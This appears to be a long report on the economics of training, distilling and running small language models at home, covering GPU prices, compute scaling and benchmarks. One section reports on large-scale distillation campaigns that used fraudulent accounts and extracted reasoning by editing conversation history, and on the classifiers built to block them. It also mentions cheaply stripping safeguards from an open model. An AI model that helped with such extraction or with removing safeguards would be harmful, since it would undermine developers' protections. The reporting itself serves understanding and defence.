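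The price of the best home card, the RTX 5090, has risen far above the long-run trend. If price-performance had kept doubling every two and a half years, a card that fast would have cost about $1,300 by September 2026. The actual price was nearly four times that, at $5,000. Gaming cards have also lost most of their price advantage over data-centre chips. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) gives the RTX 5090's peak speed as 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At the card's launch price, that was 105 billion operations a second per dollar, almost three times the 38 billion for an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. At $5,000, the RTX 5090's figure falls to 42 billion.

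The shortage will probably last into 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's largest customers expect to pay over 15% more for its AI servers from early that year because of memory prices. In *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, Leong (2026) expected Nvidia to add up to $500 to the list prices of its gaming cards in November. Neither report gives an end date. Memory makers have often overbuilt after a shortage and driven prices back down, so the trend of the past two years may not be permanent.

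### Owning and renting

People without a powerful machine can pay a company to run a model for them, and that has become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest price any provider charged for each model between April 2024 and autumn 2025, multiplied by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. A model that reasons at length therefore counts as more expensive, even if each token is cheap. For a fixed score on science or mathematics tests, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

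To find out how much of this came from better models, they looked only at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can offer them. They then divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year. Someone who owns a machine gets that gain free by downloading a better model, but does not benefit from cheaper chips or price wars between providers, so renting has been getting cheaper relative to owning.

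Rates varied widely around the average. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of science scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, and there was too little data on programming to be sure of any progress. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because people moved to larger models that reason for longer. Their data ends before the worst of the memory shortage, which may have slowed the fall in prices since then.

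Providers can charge so little partly because they keep their chips busy. In the example above, the arithmetic takes about a seventeenth as long as reading the parameters. If 17 people were using the model at once, the card could read each parameter once and use it for all of them, producing 17 tokens in about the time it now takes to produce one. A household rarely has that many people using a model at once, and the card would have room only for short conversations. After loading the model it has about 15 GB left, enough for 17 conversations of roughly 3,000 tokens each if every token takes as much memory as Popular AI reported for a 32B model. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's B300 has 270 GB, and its provider can use it to serve customers in other time zones when local demand falls overnight.

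According to Epoch AI, data centres' capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measures the capacity to run agents with an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic.

Owning a home card should make more sense for training, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Karpathy paid $3 an hour for an H100, which does about four times as much work per hour as an RTX 5090. At that rate, and with electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 5090 bought for $1,999 would pay for itself after about four months of training day and night. At $5,000, it would take more than ten months, or ten years for someone who trains for two hours a day, by which time the card will be obsolete. These estimates leave out the cost of the rest of the computer and assume that the rental price holds.

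For occasional jobs, renting is much cheaper than buying. The fine-tuning run from the first section, which takes four and a half hours on a gaming card, would cost about $3.40 on a rented H100. The price of gaming cards therefore has little effect on who can adapt a model. It matters most to people who want to run a model privately, or to keep a version that no provider can withdraw.

### A thousand years, ten doublings

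Training the 27B model from scratch would take one gaming card a little over a thousand years. That assumed 10^14 operations a second, about half the RTX 5090's peak and well within the 20% to 70% that Epoch AI gives as typical for training. Since

$$2^{10} = 1024,$$

the card has to become ten times twice as fast, at the same price, for the job to take one year. If price-performance doubles every two years, that takes twenty years.

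| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Ten doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | data-centre chips, 2023–2025 | 17 years | 2043 |
| 2.0 years | 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre cards | 20 years | 2046 |
| 2.5 years | all graphics cards, 2006–2021 | 25 years | 2051 |
| 2.95 years | best-value cards, 2006–2021 | 30 years | 2056 |

The later dates are more plausible for home users, because only the last two rows include gaming cards. The shortage makes little difference here. If the RTX 5090 stayed at $5,000 for good and progress resumed from there, a buyer with $2,000 would wait another two and a half to four years.

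Memory is the more serious problem. Training the model takes 432 GB, 13.5 times what the RTX 5090 has. If memory per dollar grows 9% a year, a card with that much at the same price is 30 years away, so on most of these trends a card would be fast enough before it had enough memory. After twenty years at the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a card would also do about 230 times as many operations for every byte it can read, so memory bandwidth would probably limit even training, and the card might spend much of its time waiting for data.

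The set of fourteen cards from the first section already has enough memory. Cutting the job from 73 years to one would take just over six doublings in speed at the same total price, which could happen by about 2039. The fourteen cards cost $70,000 at the September price, up from $28,000 at launch. Pooling cards with strangers over the internet spreads this cost but brings the difficulties described earlier.

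All these dates are for a model released in August 2026 and trained the way developers train models now. The estimate of 2034 in the section on training at home is much earlier because it used Karpathy's rate, which includes gains from better methods and data.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has described a much faster trend, with chips improving 25-fold every five years. At that rate, ten doublings would take only 11 years. But Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that "Huang's law" compares speeds in different number formats, from 16 bits down to 4. A chip can do more operations when each number is shorter, but 4-bit numbers can't be shortened much further, and training a model needs more precision than running it.

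For one card to train the 27B model in a year by 2036, arithmetic per dollar on gaming cards would have to double every year, more than twice as fast as it has so far. Memory per dollar would also have to double every two years and eight months instead of every eight years. No data on consumer hardware suggests that either will happen.

Cheaper memory alone would let more people run capable models at home. If memory per dollar grows 9% a year, a card with 128 GB at the RTX 5090's launch price is 16 years away. If memory makers overbuild and memory per dollar starts doubling every two years, such a card would arrive four years after prices return to their 2025 level. A household could then run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which today takes a 128 GB machine, on a high-end gaming card. Until then, people who want to run better models at home depend mostly on developers making the models smaller, much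 as they did while the top MacBook Pro stayed at 128 GB for two years.

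## Is a smaller model cheaper to train?

A small model can cost its developer more to train than a larger model of similar ability, though people who run it at home pay none of that cost. The developer can make up for the missing parameters by overtraining or distillation, both of which add costs.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

The standard rule for how much text a model needs comes from DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Parameters and text should grow in step, they found, so a developer who doubles one should double the other. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with $N$ parameters that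 gives

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2.$$

If training data shrinks in proportion to model size, a model half the size takes a quarter of the compute. Small models are therefore very cheap to train if they don't need to match the performance of large ones.

Most large models of the time were trained on far too little text for their size. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher had only 1 or 2 tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes this to earlier research that extrapolated from the first part of training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a smaller model, on about four times as much text. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than Gopher. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found nearly the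 same best ratio of tokens to parameters on a different collection of text.

In 2022, a smaller model was better value because training the large ones had wasted compute. When a model has fewer than 20 training tokens per parameter, a developer can improve it by shrinking it and adding text, without using more compute. Once the ratio reaches 20, any further cut in size takes more compute to match the same performance.

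### Overtraining

The 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect many users therefore overtrain small models, using far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from April 2024, is a good example to compare with Chinchilla.

$$\text{Chinchilla:}\quad 6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.9 \times 10^{23}$$

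$$\text{Llama 3 8B:}\quad 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

Meta reports that its 8B model scores 66.6% on MMLU, about a point less than Chinchilla. At 4 bits per parameter, the 8B model takes up 4 GB, while Chinchilla would take up 35 GB. But training the 8B model took 22% more operations than training Chinchilla.

Meta also had two more years of experience in selecting text, so the comparison somewhat flatters the small model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula that takes this advantage away, because it assumes the same quality of text for every model:

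$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The Chinchilla paper's formula predicts pretraining loss ($L$) from the number of parameters ($N$) and training tokens ($D$), plus a loss that no model can avoid ($E$). With the paper's constants, the predicted loss is 1.94 for the 70B model, Chinchilla, and 1.95 for the 8B model. To match Chinchilla, the 8B model would need about 26 trillion tokens and twice Chinchilla's compute. A model with fewer than about 3 billion parameters could never match it, however many tokens it was trained on, because the $N$ term alone would be too large. These limits depend heavily on the constants. Epoch AI refitted the formula to the same experiments in 2024, and with its constants even an 8B model's loss would always be slightly higher than Chinchilla's.

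Other developers have gone much further than Meta. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 17.5 times as much text as the 20-token rule recommends. For almost all recent models of that size, the multiple is above 10. The figures for Gemma 3 and Qwen3 below come from Google's and Alibaba's 2025 technical reports.

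| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70B | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| OLMo-7B | 7B | 2.46 trillion | 350 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²² |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 14 trillion | 520 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
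| Qwen3-8B | 8.2B | 36 trillion | 4,400 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen3-4B fits on a phone, yet it took about 1.5 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla. This report has so far assumed that Qwen3.8-27B was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which may be too low. If Alibaba used 36 trillion again, pretraining took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the single gaming card from the first section would need 1,850 years instead of 1,000.

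*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) reports that the performance of 8B- and 70B-parameter models was still improving log-linearly at 15 trillion tokens of training text. Each doubling of the text therefore brings about the same gain in performance, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

Whether overtraining pays depends on how much people use the model. Llama 3 8B took 1.3 × 10²³ more operations to train than Chinchilla, but generates each token with 1.24 × 10¹¹ fewer. It makes up the difference after

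$$\frac{1.3 \times 10^{23}}{1.24 \times 10^{11}} \approx 1.1 \text{ trillion tokens.}$$

A provider that serves ten billion tokens a day saves enough compute to make up for the extra training in three and a half months, while a household that generates a million a day would need almost 3,000 years. Overtraining therefore makes sense for a company with millions of users, or for one that gives the model away and counts other people's savings as a benefit. Someone training a model for personal use would do better to stay near 20 tokens per parameter, if memory allowed it. A year on one gaming card provides enough compute to train a 5.2B model on about 100 billion tokens, but the training needs 83 GB of memory and the card has 32, so the home trainer ends up with a smaller, overtrained model anyway.

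### Distillation, and what the teacher costs

Distillation promises the same small model for less text. In its original form it replaces the answer key used in pretraining:

1. A large finished model, the teacher, reads a piece of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next.
2. The small model, the student, reads the same text and makes its own prediction.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

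Ordinary training shows a model only which word followed "the cat sat on the". The teacher's probabilities also indicate that "sofa" would have been reasonable and "although" would not, so each token gives the student more information.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did the largest controlled study of when this is worthwhile. Working mostly at Apple, they trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With the usual rules of thumb for operations, their cost formula becomes

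$$\text{operations} \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

where $S$ stands for the student and $T$ for the teacher. The first term is the student's training and the second is the teacher's work in predicting every token. The third term is the teacher's own training, which drops out if the teacher already exists.

A teacher's predictions can take more computation than training the student. If Meta had trained an 8B student on 15 trillion tokens with a 70B teacher, training the student would still have taken 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the teacher's predictions would have added 2.1 × 10²⁴, almost three times as much. To save computation, a developer has to use much less text, or store the predictions and train several students on them.

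Busbridge and colleagues found that when compute is limited, a student model learns more from a teacher model's predictions than from plain text. With enough compute, ordinary training catches up, though larger students need more compute to reach that point. Improving the teacher helps only up to a point, after which the student gets worse because it can no longer follow the teacher's predictions. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is always the better choice.

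This result favours companies that already have a large model. Google, for example, needs its Gemini models for its products anyway, and it trained Gemma 3 by distillation. A newcomer without a teacher would save nothing by building one. An open-weight teacher removes the third term, but the newcomer still has to pay for the other two. The study measured loss rather than success at tasks. It also covered only distillation during pretraining, but much of the recent progress in small models came from distilling at a later stage.

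### Learning from worked answers

That later stage is far cheaper because the student is already pretrained and the teacher generates solutions to a limited number of problems. The developer then fine-tunes the student on those solutions as if they were ordinary text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works with any model that answers questions over the internet.

In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into six Qwen and Llama models by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions. The 32B version solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, it reached 47%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists the distilled model at 62, compared with 47 for Alibaba's chat version of the 32B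 model.

Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models with a method it calls "strong-to-weak distillation". The smaller model first learns from answers written by larger models. It then writes its own answers, and a larger model supplies its probabilities for each token to correct the smaller model's mistakes. In Alibaba's test on the 8B model, this second step took 1,800 GPU hours and brought the model's AIME 2024 score to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 GPU hours and reached 67.6%.

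At Karpathy's rate of $3 an hour, 1,800 GPU hours cost $5,400. Meta reports 1.3 million GPU hours for Llama 3 8B, which would cost $3.9 million at the same rate, and pretraining Qwen3-8B took two and a half times as many operations. The $5,400 step gives the model much of its reasoning skill, but it works only because somebody has already paid for pretraining.

Universities can afford distillation, the cheap step of training an existing model on another model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation leaves a developer dependent on breakthroughs by others.

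The best-known American example, s1-32B, used even less. A team from Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute and the start-up Contextual AI collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $21. The model scored 59.6 on GPQA Diamond, nearly as high as DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. It started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Llama 3 8B's.

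### Who makes the small models

Epoch AI's comparison of gaming-card models with the frontier lists 44 open models, from August 2023 to August 2025, that were small enough for one card. Counting them by maker shows reasonably well who could produce a good small model in those two years.

| Maker | Entries |
|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 12 |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Microsoft | 4 |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, LG | 3 each |
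| Tencent, the s1 team | 2 each |
| OpenAI, IBM, Xiaomi, Technology Innovation Institute, Nous Research, LMSYS | 1 each |

Nearly all of these are large companies. Mistral is a start-up with billions in funding, and the government of Abu Dhabi backs the Technology Innovation Institute. The exceptions are the s1 team, the small start-up Nous Research and LMSYS, a group of university researchers. Their four entries are all adaptations of a company's model, not models trained from scratch. The s1 team used Qwen twice, Nous used Mistral, and LMSYS built Vicuna on Meta's Llama 2.

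DeepSeek's three entries are also built on Qwen models, so Alibaba did the pretraining for 17 of the 44. Epoch AI selected models at or near the best performance for their size, which leaves out weaker models that small organisations trained themselves, such as OLMo-7B. At Meta's cost per operation, pretraining OLMo-7B would cost about $560,000, an amount a non-profit can raise.

### What a few thousand dollars can buy

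The strongest counterexamples come from developers who gave up on general ability. In November 2025, the Chinese social media company Weibo released VibeThinker-1.5B, which solved 80.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek's R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters, solved 79.8%. Weibo says VibeThinker-1.5B cost $7,800 to train. The company first trained the model to produce many different solutions to a problem, then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the correct ones.

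On GPQA Diamond, which also requires knowledge of science, VibeThinker scores only 46.7, while R1 scores 71.5. Weibo also started from a model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. If that model was trained on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen2.5 series, its pretraining would cost about $900,000 at Meta's rate, over a hundred times what Weibo spent. VibeThinker is good evidence that a small company can make an existing model excellent at one thing, but it provides little evidence about training a model from scratch.

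The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published in October 2025, was trained from scratch. It has 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3 8B. The model drafts an answer to a puzzle, then improves it by running the same small network repeatedly. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids, and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most large language models at the time. Training took about two days on four H100s and cost less than $500.

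A gaming card could do this job in a week or two, so an individual could train a model from scratch that beats far larger ones at something difficult. But the model cannot read or write a sentence, it needs separate training for each kind of puzzle, and the method has no obvious extension to the open-ended work people use chatbots for. Still, the price of training is no longer much of an obstacle for narrow problems with clear right answers.

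### The dispute over closed models as teachers

Adapting a model on a small budget depends on a base model that someone else trained, and often on someone else's teacher model too. Access to the best teacher models became a political issue in 2026. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission, but AsiaOne notes that distillation itself is not illegal.

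In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also calls distillation a legitimate method that leading developers routinely apply to their own models.

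In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. They put the total at billions of tokens and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The advisory also says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory does not establish what went into the originals.

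China rejects the charge, and CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes its commerce ministry as saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models.

Sources also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The volume of distilled data does not settle the question, since small amounts can have a large effect. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 36 trillion that Qwen3 was trained on, but s1-32B gained over 12 points on GPQA Diamond from only 1,000 examples. Worked answers can probably explain much of a model's skill at reasoning and coding, but its broader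 underlying ability still has to come from pretraining.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, describes Anthropic's test of how much a student model learns from another model's reasoning. A student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowers the student's score by nearly nine points, but a student can still learn a great deal from the summaries.

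Anthropic's newer defences focus on protecting Claude's reasoning. New customers can no longer edit a conversation's history, which had been one way to extract the reasoning, and a classifier blocks requests that try to make Claude write it out. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. Distillers are paying customers, and turning them away reportedly cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar defences because distillers will otherwise move to models with weaker protection.

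Defences against distillation may be working. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing one anonymous source, that Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. New American limits on renting chips abroad could delay the model further. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design lets it match models three to four times that size. If that is true, a developer can still make progress after losing some of its access to the closed models it distils from.

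The American government had taken little legal action against distillation by the end of the year. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology, and Z.AI was already on it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had added no company to the list for distillation and had issued no comprehensive policy on it. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of American models, and to sanction the laboratories involved. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also recommends penalizing illicit extraction and building an American alternative to China's open-weight models.

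People with gaming cards rarely distil from Claude directly. They download a model from Alibaba or Z.AI and benefit from whatever those companies learned from American models. If the defences against distillation hold, open-weight models will probably improve more slowly, and home users will notice even though they broke no one's terms. Developers could still distil from open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose licence explicitly allows it.

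### Who can train, adapt and run

Smaller models most help people who only want to run a model. With overtraining, the developer spends more on training so that users spend less on running the model, and a household can benefit from a multimillion-dollar training run by downloading a 5 GB file.

Almost anyone with the right skills can now afford to adapt a model. The examples above cost between $21 and $7,800, and using a smaller base model lowers the cost further. Harmful changes are cheap too. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Z.AI's open model, which is unusually capable at hacking.

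Training a general model from scratch is still a job for institutions. A non-profit or a large university can afford something like OLMo-7B. A 27B model trained on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $18 million at Meta's rate, or $7 million if the developer kept its processors as busy as Karpathy did. A medium-sized company or a national research programme could afford that, but it would also need the text and the experience. A hobbyist could not afford to train even a 4B model on 36 trillion tokens, which would cost more than $4 million.

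The companies that pay to train models decide which ones everyone else can adapt. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If Alibaba stopped publishing new models, people who fine-tune Qwen would next have to adapt another company's model or find several million dollars to train their own.

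## What do small models lose?

Small models store far fewer facts than large ones, and they often score well below the best closed models on new tests of long or unfamiliar tasks. On the Artificial Analysis index, though, Qwen3.8-27B nearly matched a model about 60 times its size. How much a household would lose by running a small model depends on the work, and on whether a search tool or longer reasoning can make up the difference.

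### How many facts fit in a parameter

Nobody can work out from general knowledge what year a particular bridge opened, so a model has to store the date. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much of this kind of information a model can hold. Nobody knows how many separate facts ordinary web text contains or how often each appears, so the researchers invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then wrote these details up as short biographies with varied wording and trained models with under a billion parameters only on those biographies.

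A value drawn at random from $D$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 D$ bits, so a birthday in a given century, one of about 36,500 dates, carries about 15 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li used how well a model predicted such values to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided by its number of parameters. The result was about 2 bits per parameter for models of many shapes and sizes when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times.

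A 27B model could therefore hold

$$2 \times (2.7 \times 10^{10}) = 5.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits,}$$

or 6.75 GB. That is room for about 3.5 billion birthdays, ignoring the space for the names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain under 14 billion bits of knowledge, which even a 7B model could hold.

Real models probably get nowhere near this limit. By a rough count, one of the invented biographies takes 70 tokens and carries 50 bits. Showing a model 54 billion bits' worth of them 1,000 times each would take

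$$\frac{5.4 \times 10^{10}}{50} \times 70 \times 1000 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens,}$$

twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Most web text also contains little worth remembering. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 appearances per fact. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two, so better-organised data can fit more facts into the same model.

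Storing parameters at 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing them at 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At 4 bits, the 27B model would hold about 19 billion bits. A 13.5B model at 8 bits takes up the same 13.5 GB and could hold 27 billion, so the usual advice to run the largest model that fits at 4 bits may be wrong for someone who mainly wants facts. However, the loss applies to models filled to capacity, and the experiment used a quantization method from 2022.

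A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less factual knowledge than a dense model of the same total size, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. Storing facts depends much more on memory than on computation, and home machines are short of memory.

### Obscure facts in real models

Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, looked for the same limit in models that people use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. An easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Six models of increasing size define the first six tiers. Each tier holds the questions that its model answered but the next smaller one did not, and the seventh holds those that none of the six could answer.

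The first version covered 89 open models and the current one covers 93, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A straight line fits their scores well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159 \times \log_{10} N + \text{constant}$$

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. At that rate, a 27B model would score 28 points lower than one with 1.6 trillion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment would suggest.

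Bojie Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. If the densing law held for facts, with density doubling every 3.5 months, models of a given size would gain as much in that time as they would from doubling in size, or about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, matching the gain from doubling a model's size would take more than a year.

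Scores that developers published for other tests show the contrast:

| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning | 2.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge and reasoning | 0.8 points |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 0.6 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual answers | 0.03 points |

The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it is consistent with the larger set. Small models have become much better at reasoning while storing about as many obscure facts as before.

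The lack of progress is a little surprising, since developers now train small models on far more text, so each fact should appear more often. Newer models might decline to answer more often, which counts as not knowing under the current scoring. But the first version deducted points for wrong answers, which favours models that decline, and it showed no progress either.

### What the critics found

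Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code behind the first version and found serious faults. In the paper, a model's score in a tier could go below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess more. Without the adjustment, scores for models under a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, and scores tracked model size less closely. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, though Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

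These faults badly undermined the paper's most quoted result, an estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. The critics' corrected estimate was 1.5 trillion, which they don't trust either. Bojie Li has since removed 89 questions and the penalty for wrong answers, and now estimates 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Factual recall still rose with size and did not improve over time, no matter how Benjamin and Lawrence divided up the models. These are the two findings that matter for small models. Benjamin and Lawrence object only to the claim that this "falsifies" the densing law. Xiao and colleagues never meant their law to cover the recall of obscure facts, so it may still hold for reasoning and coding even though it fails there.

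They also doubt the law itself, which they call "very suspect". They say Xiao and colleagues calibrated it on tiny models of their own, ignored obvious confounding factors and used statistical tricks that made the result look more certain. The complaint about tiny models is fair, because most of the effective sizes are extrapolations. The statistical complaint is hard to judge because they give no details.

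They also ask whether the densing law merely reflects developers spending increasing amounts of compute on small models. It probably does to a large extent, because developers now overtrain small models heavily. People who download these models still benefit, but the law would then be little evidence that capable models are getting cheaper to train, and the trend could slow when developers stop increasing their budgets.

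The shortage of facts shows up in models people run at home. In April 2026, Qwen3.5-27B matched a version of GPT-5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. On the index's factual test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Qwen scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Artificial Analysis reports that Qwen3.8-27B answers 17% of that test's questions correctly. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer 29% of the time and otherwise mostly declines.

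### Long and unfamiliar tasks

Reasoning is harder to judge, because small models have improved so much on the usual tests. Qwen3.8-27B scores 79.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 5.6% on version 4.1. On long documents, it scores 82% on an older test and 23% on a newer medical one. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* shows that the index on which the model scored 52 used the older test in both cases. But the new tests are harder for every model, so the drops alone don't measure how far a small model is behind a large one.

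*How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (November 2026) compares models on a new kind of task, in which an agent works on the parameters of a language model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 51.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6. Qwen3.8-27B scored 7.5, the best result for an open model, which put it between two small closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 6.8 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 8.9. It had matched GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier model in OpenAI's Luna line, on the August index, so it keeps up with small closed models on an unfamiliar test too. All of these small models are far behind the leading ones. The tasks are unusual, and the gap in everyday programming is probably smaller.

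On simpler agent work, the gap between small and large models can disappear. In *AgentFloor*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters against GPT-5, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier. They wrote 30 new tasks that use an invented database, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The best open model overall was Google's Gemma 4 26B.

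| Kind of task | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, no tools | 100% | 80% |
| Using one tool | 100% | 98% |
| Using two tools in sequence | 73% | 82% |
| Choosing the next step from a result | 53% | 51% |
| Combining conflicting sources | 40% | 42% |
| Long planning under fixed constraints | 0% | 10% |
| All tasks | 60.0% | 59.6% |

All of GPT-5's failures in the top row came from a single task, where it paraphrased a passage in words that the automatic marker did not recognise. If it had passed that task, it would have led by about three points overall. There were only five tasks of each kind, so the differences in the middle rows could easily be chance. The gap in long planning is statistically clearer, but size is a doubtful explanation for it because an 8B model from Mistral passed 16% of those tasks, more than GPT-5.

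*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a larger test, of 729 office-software tasks. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B both did worse than frontier models but cost about a tenth as much.

### Tuning to the test

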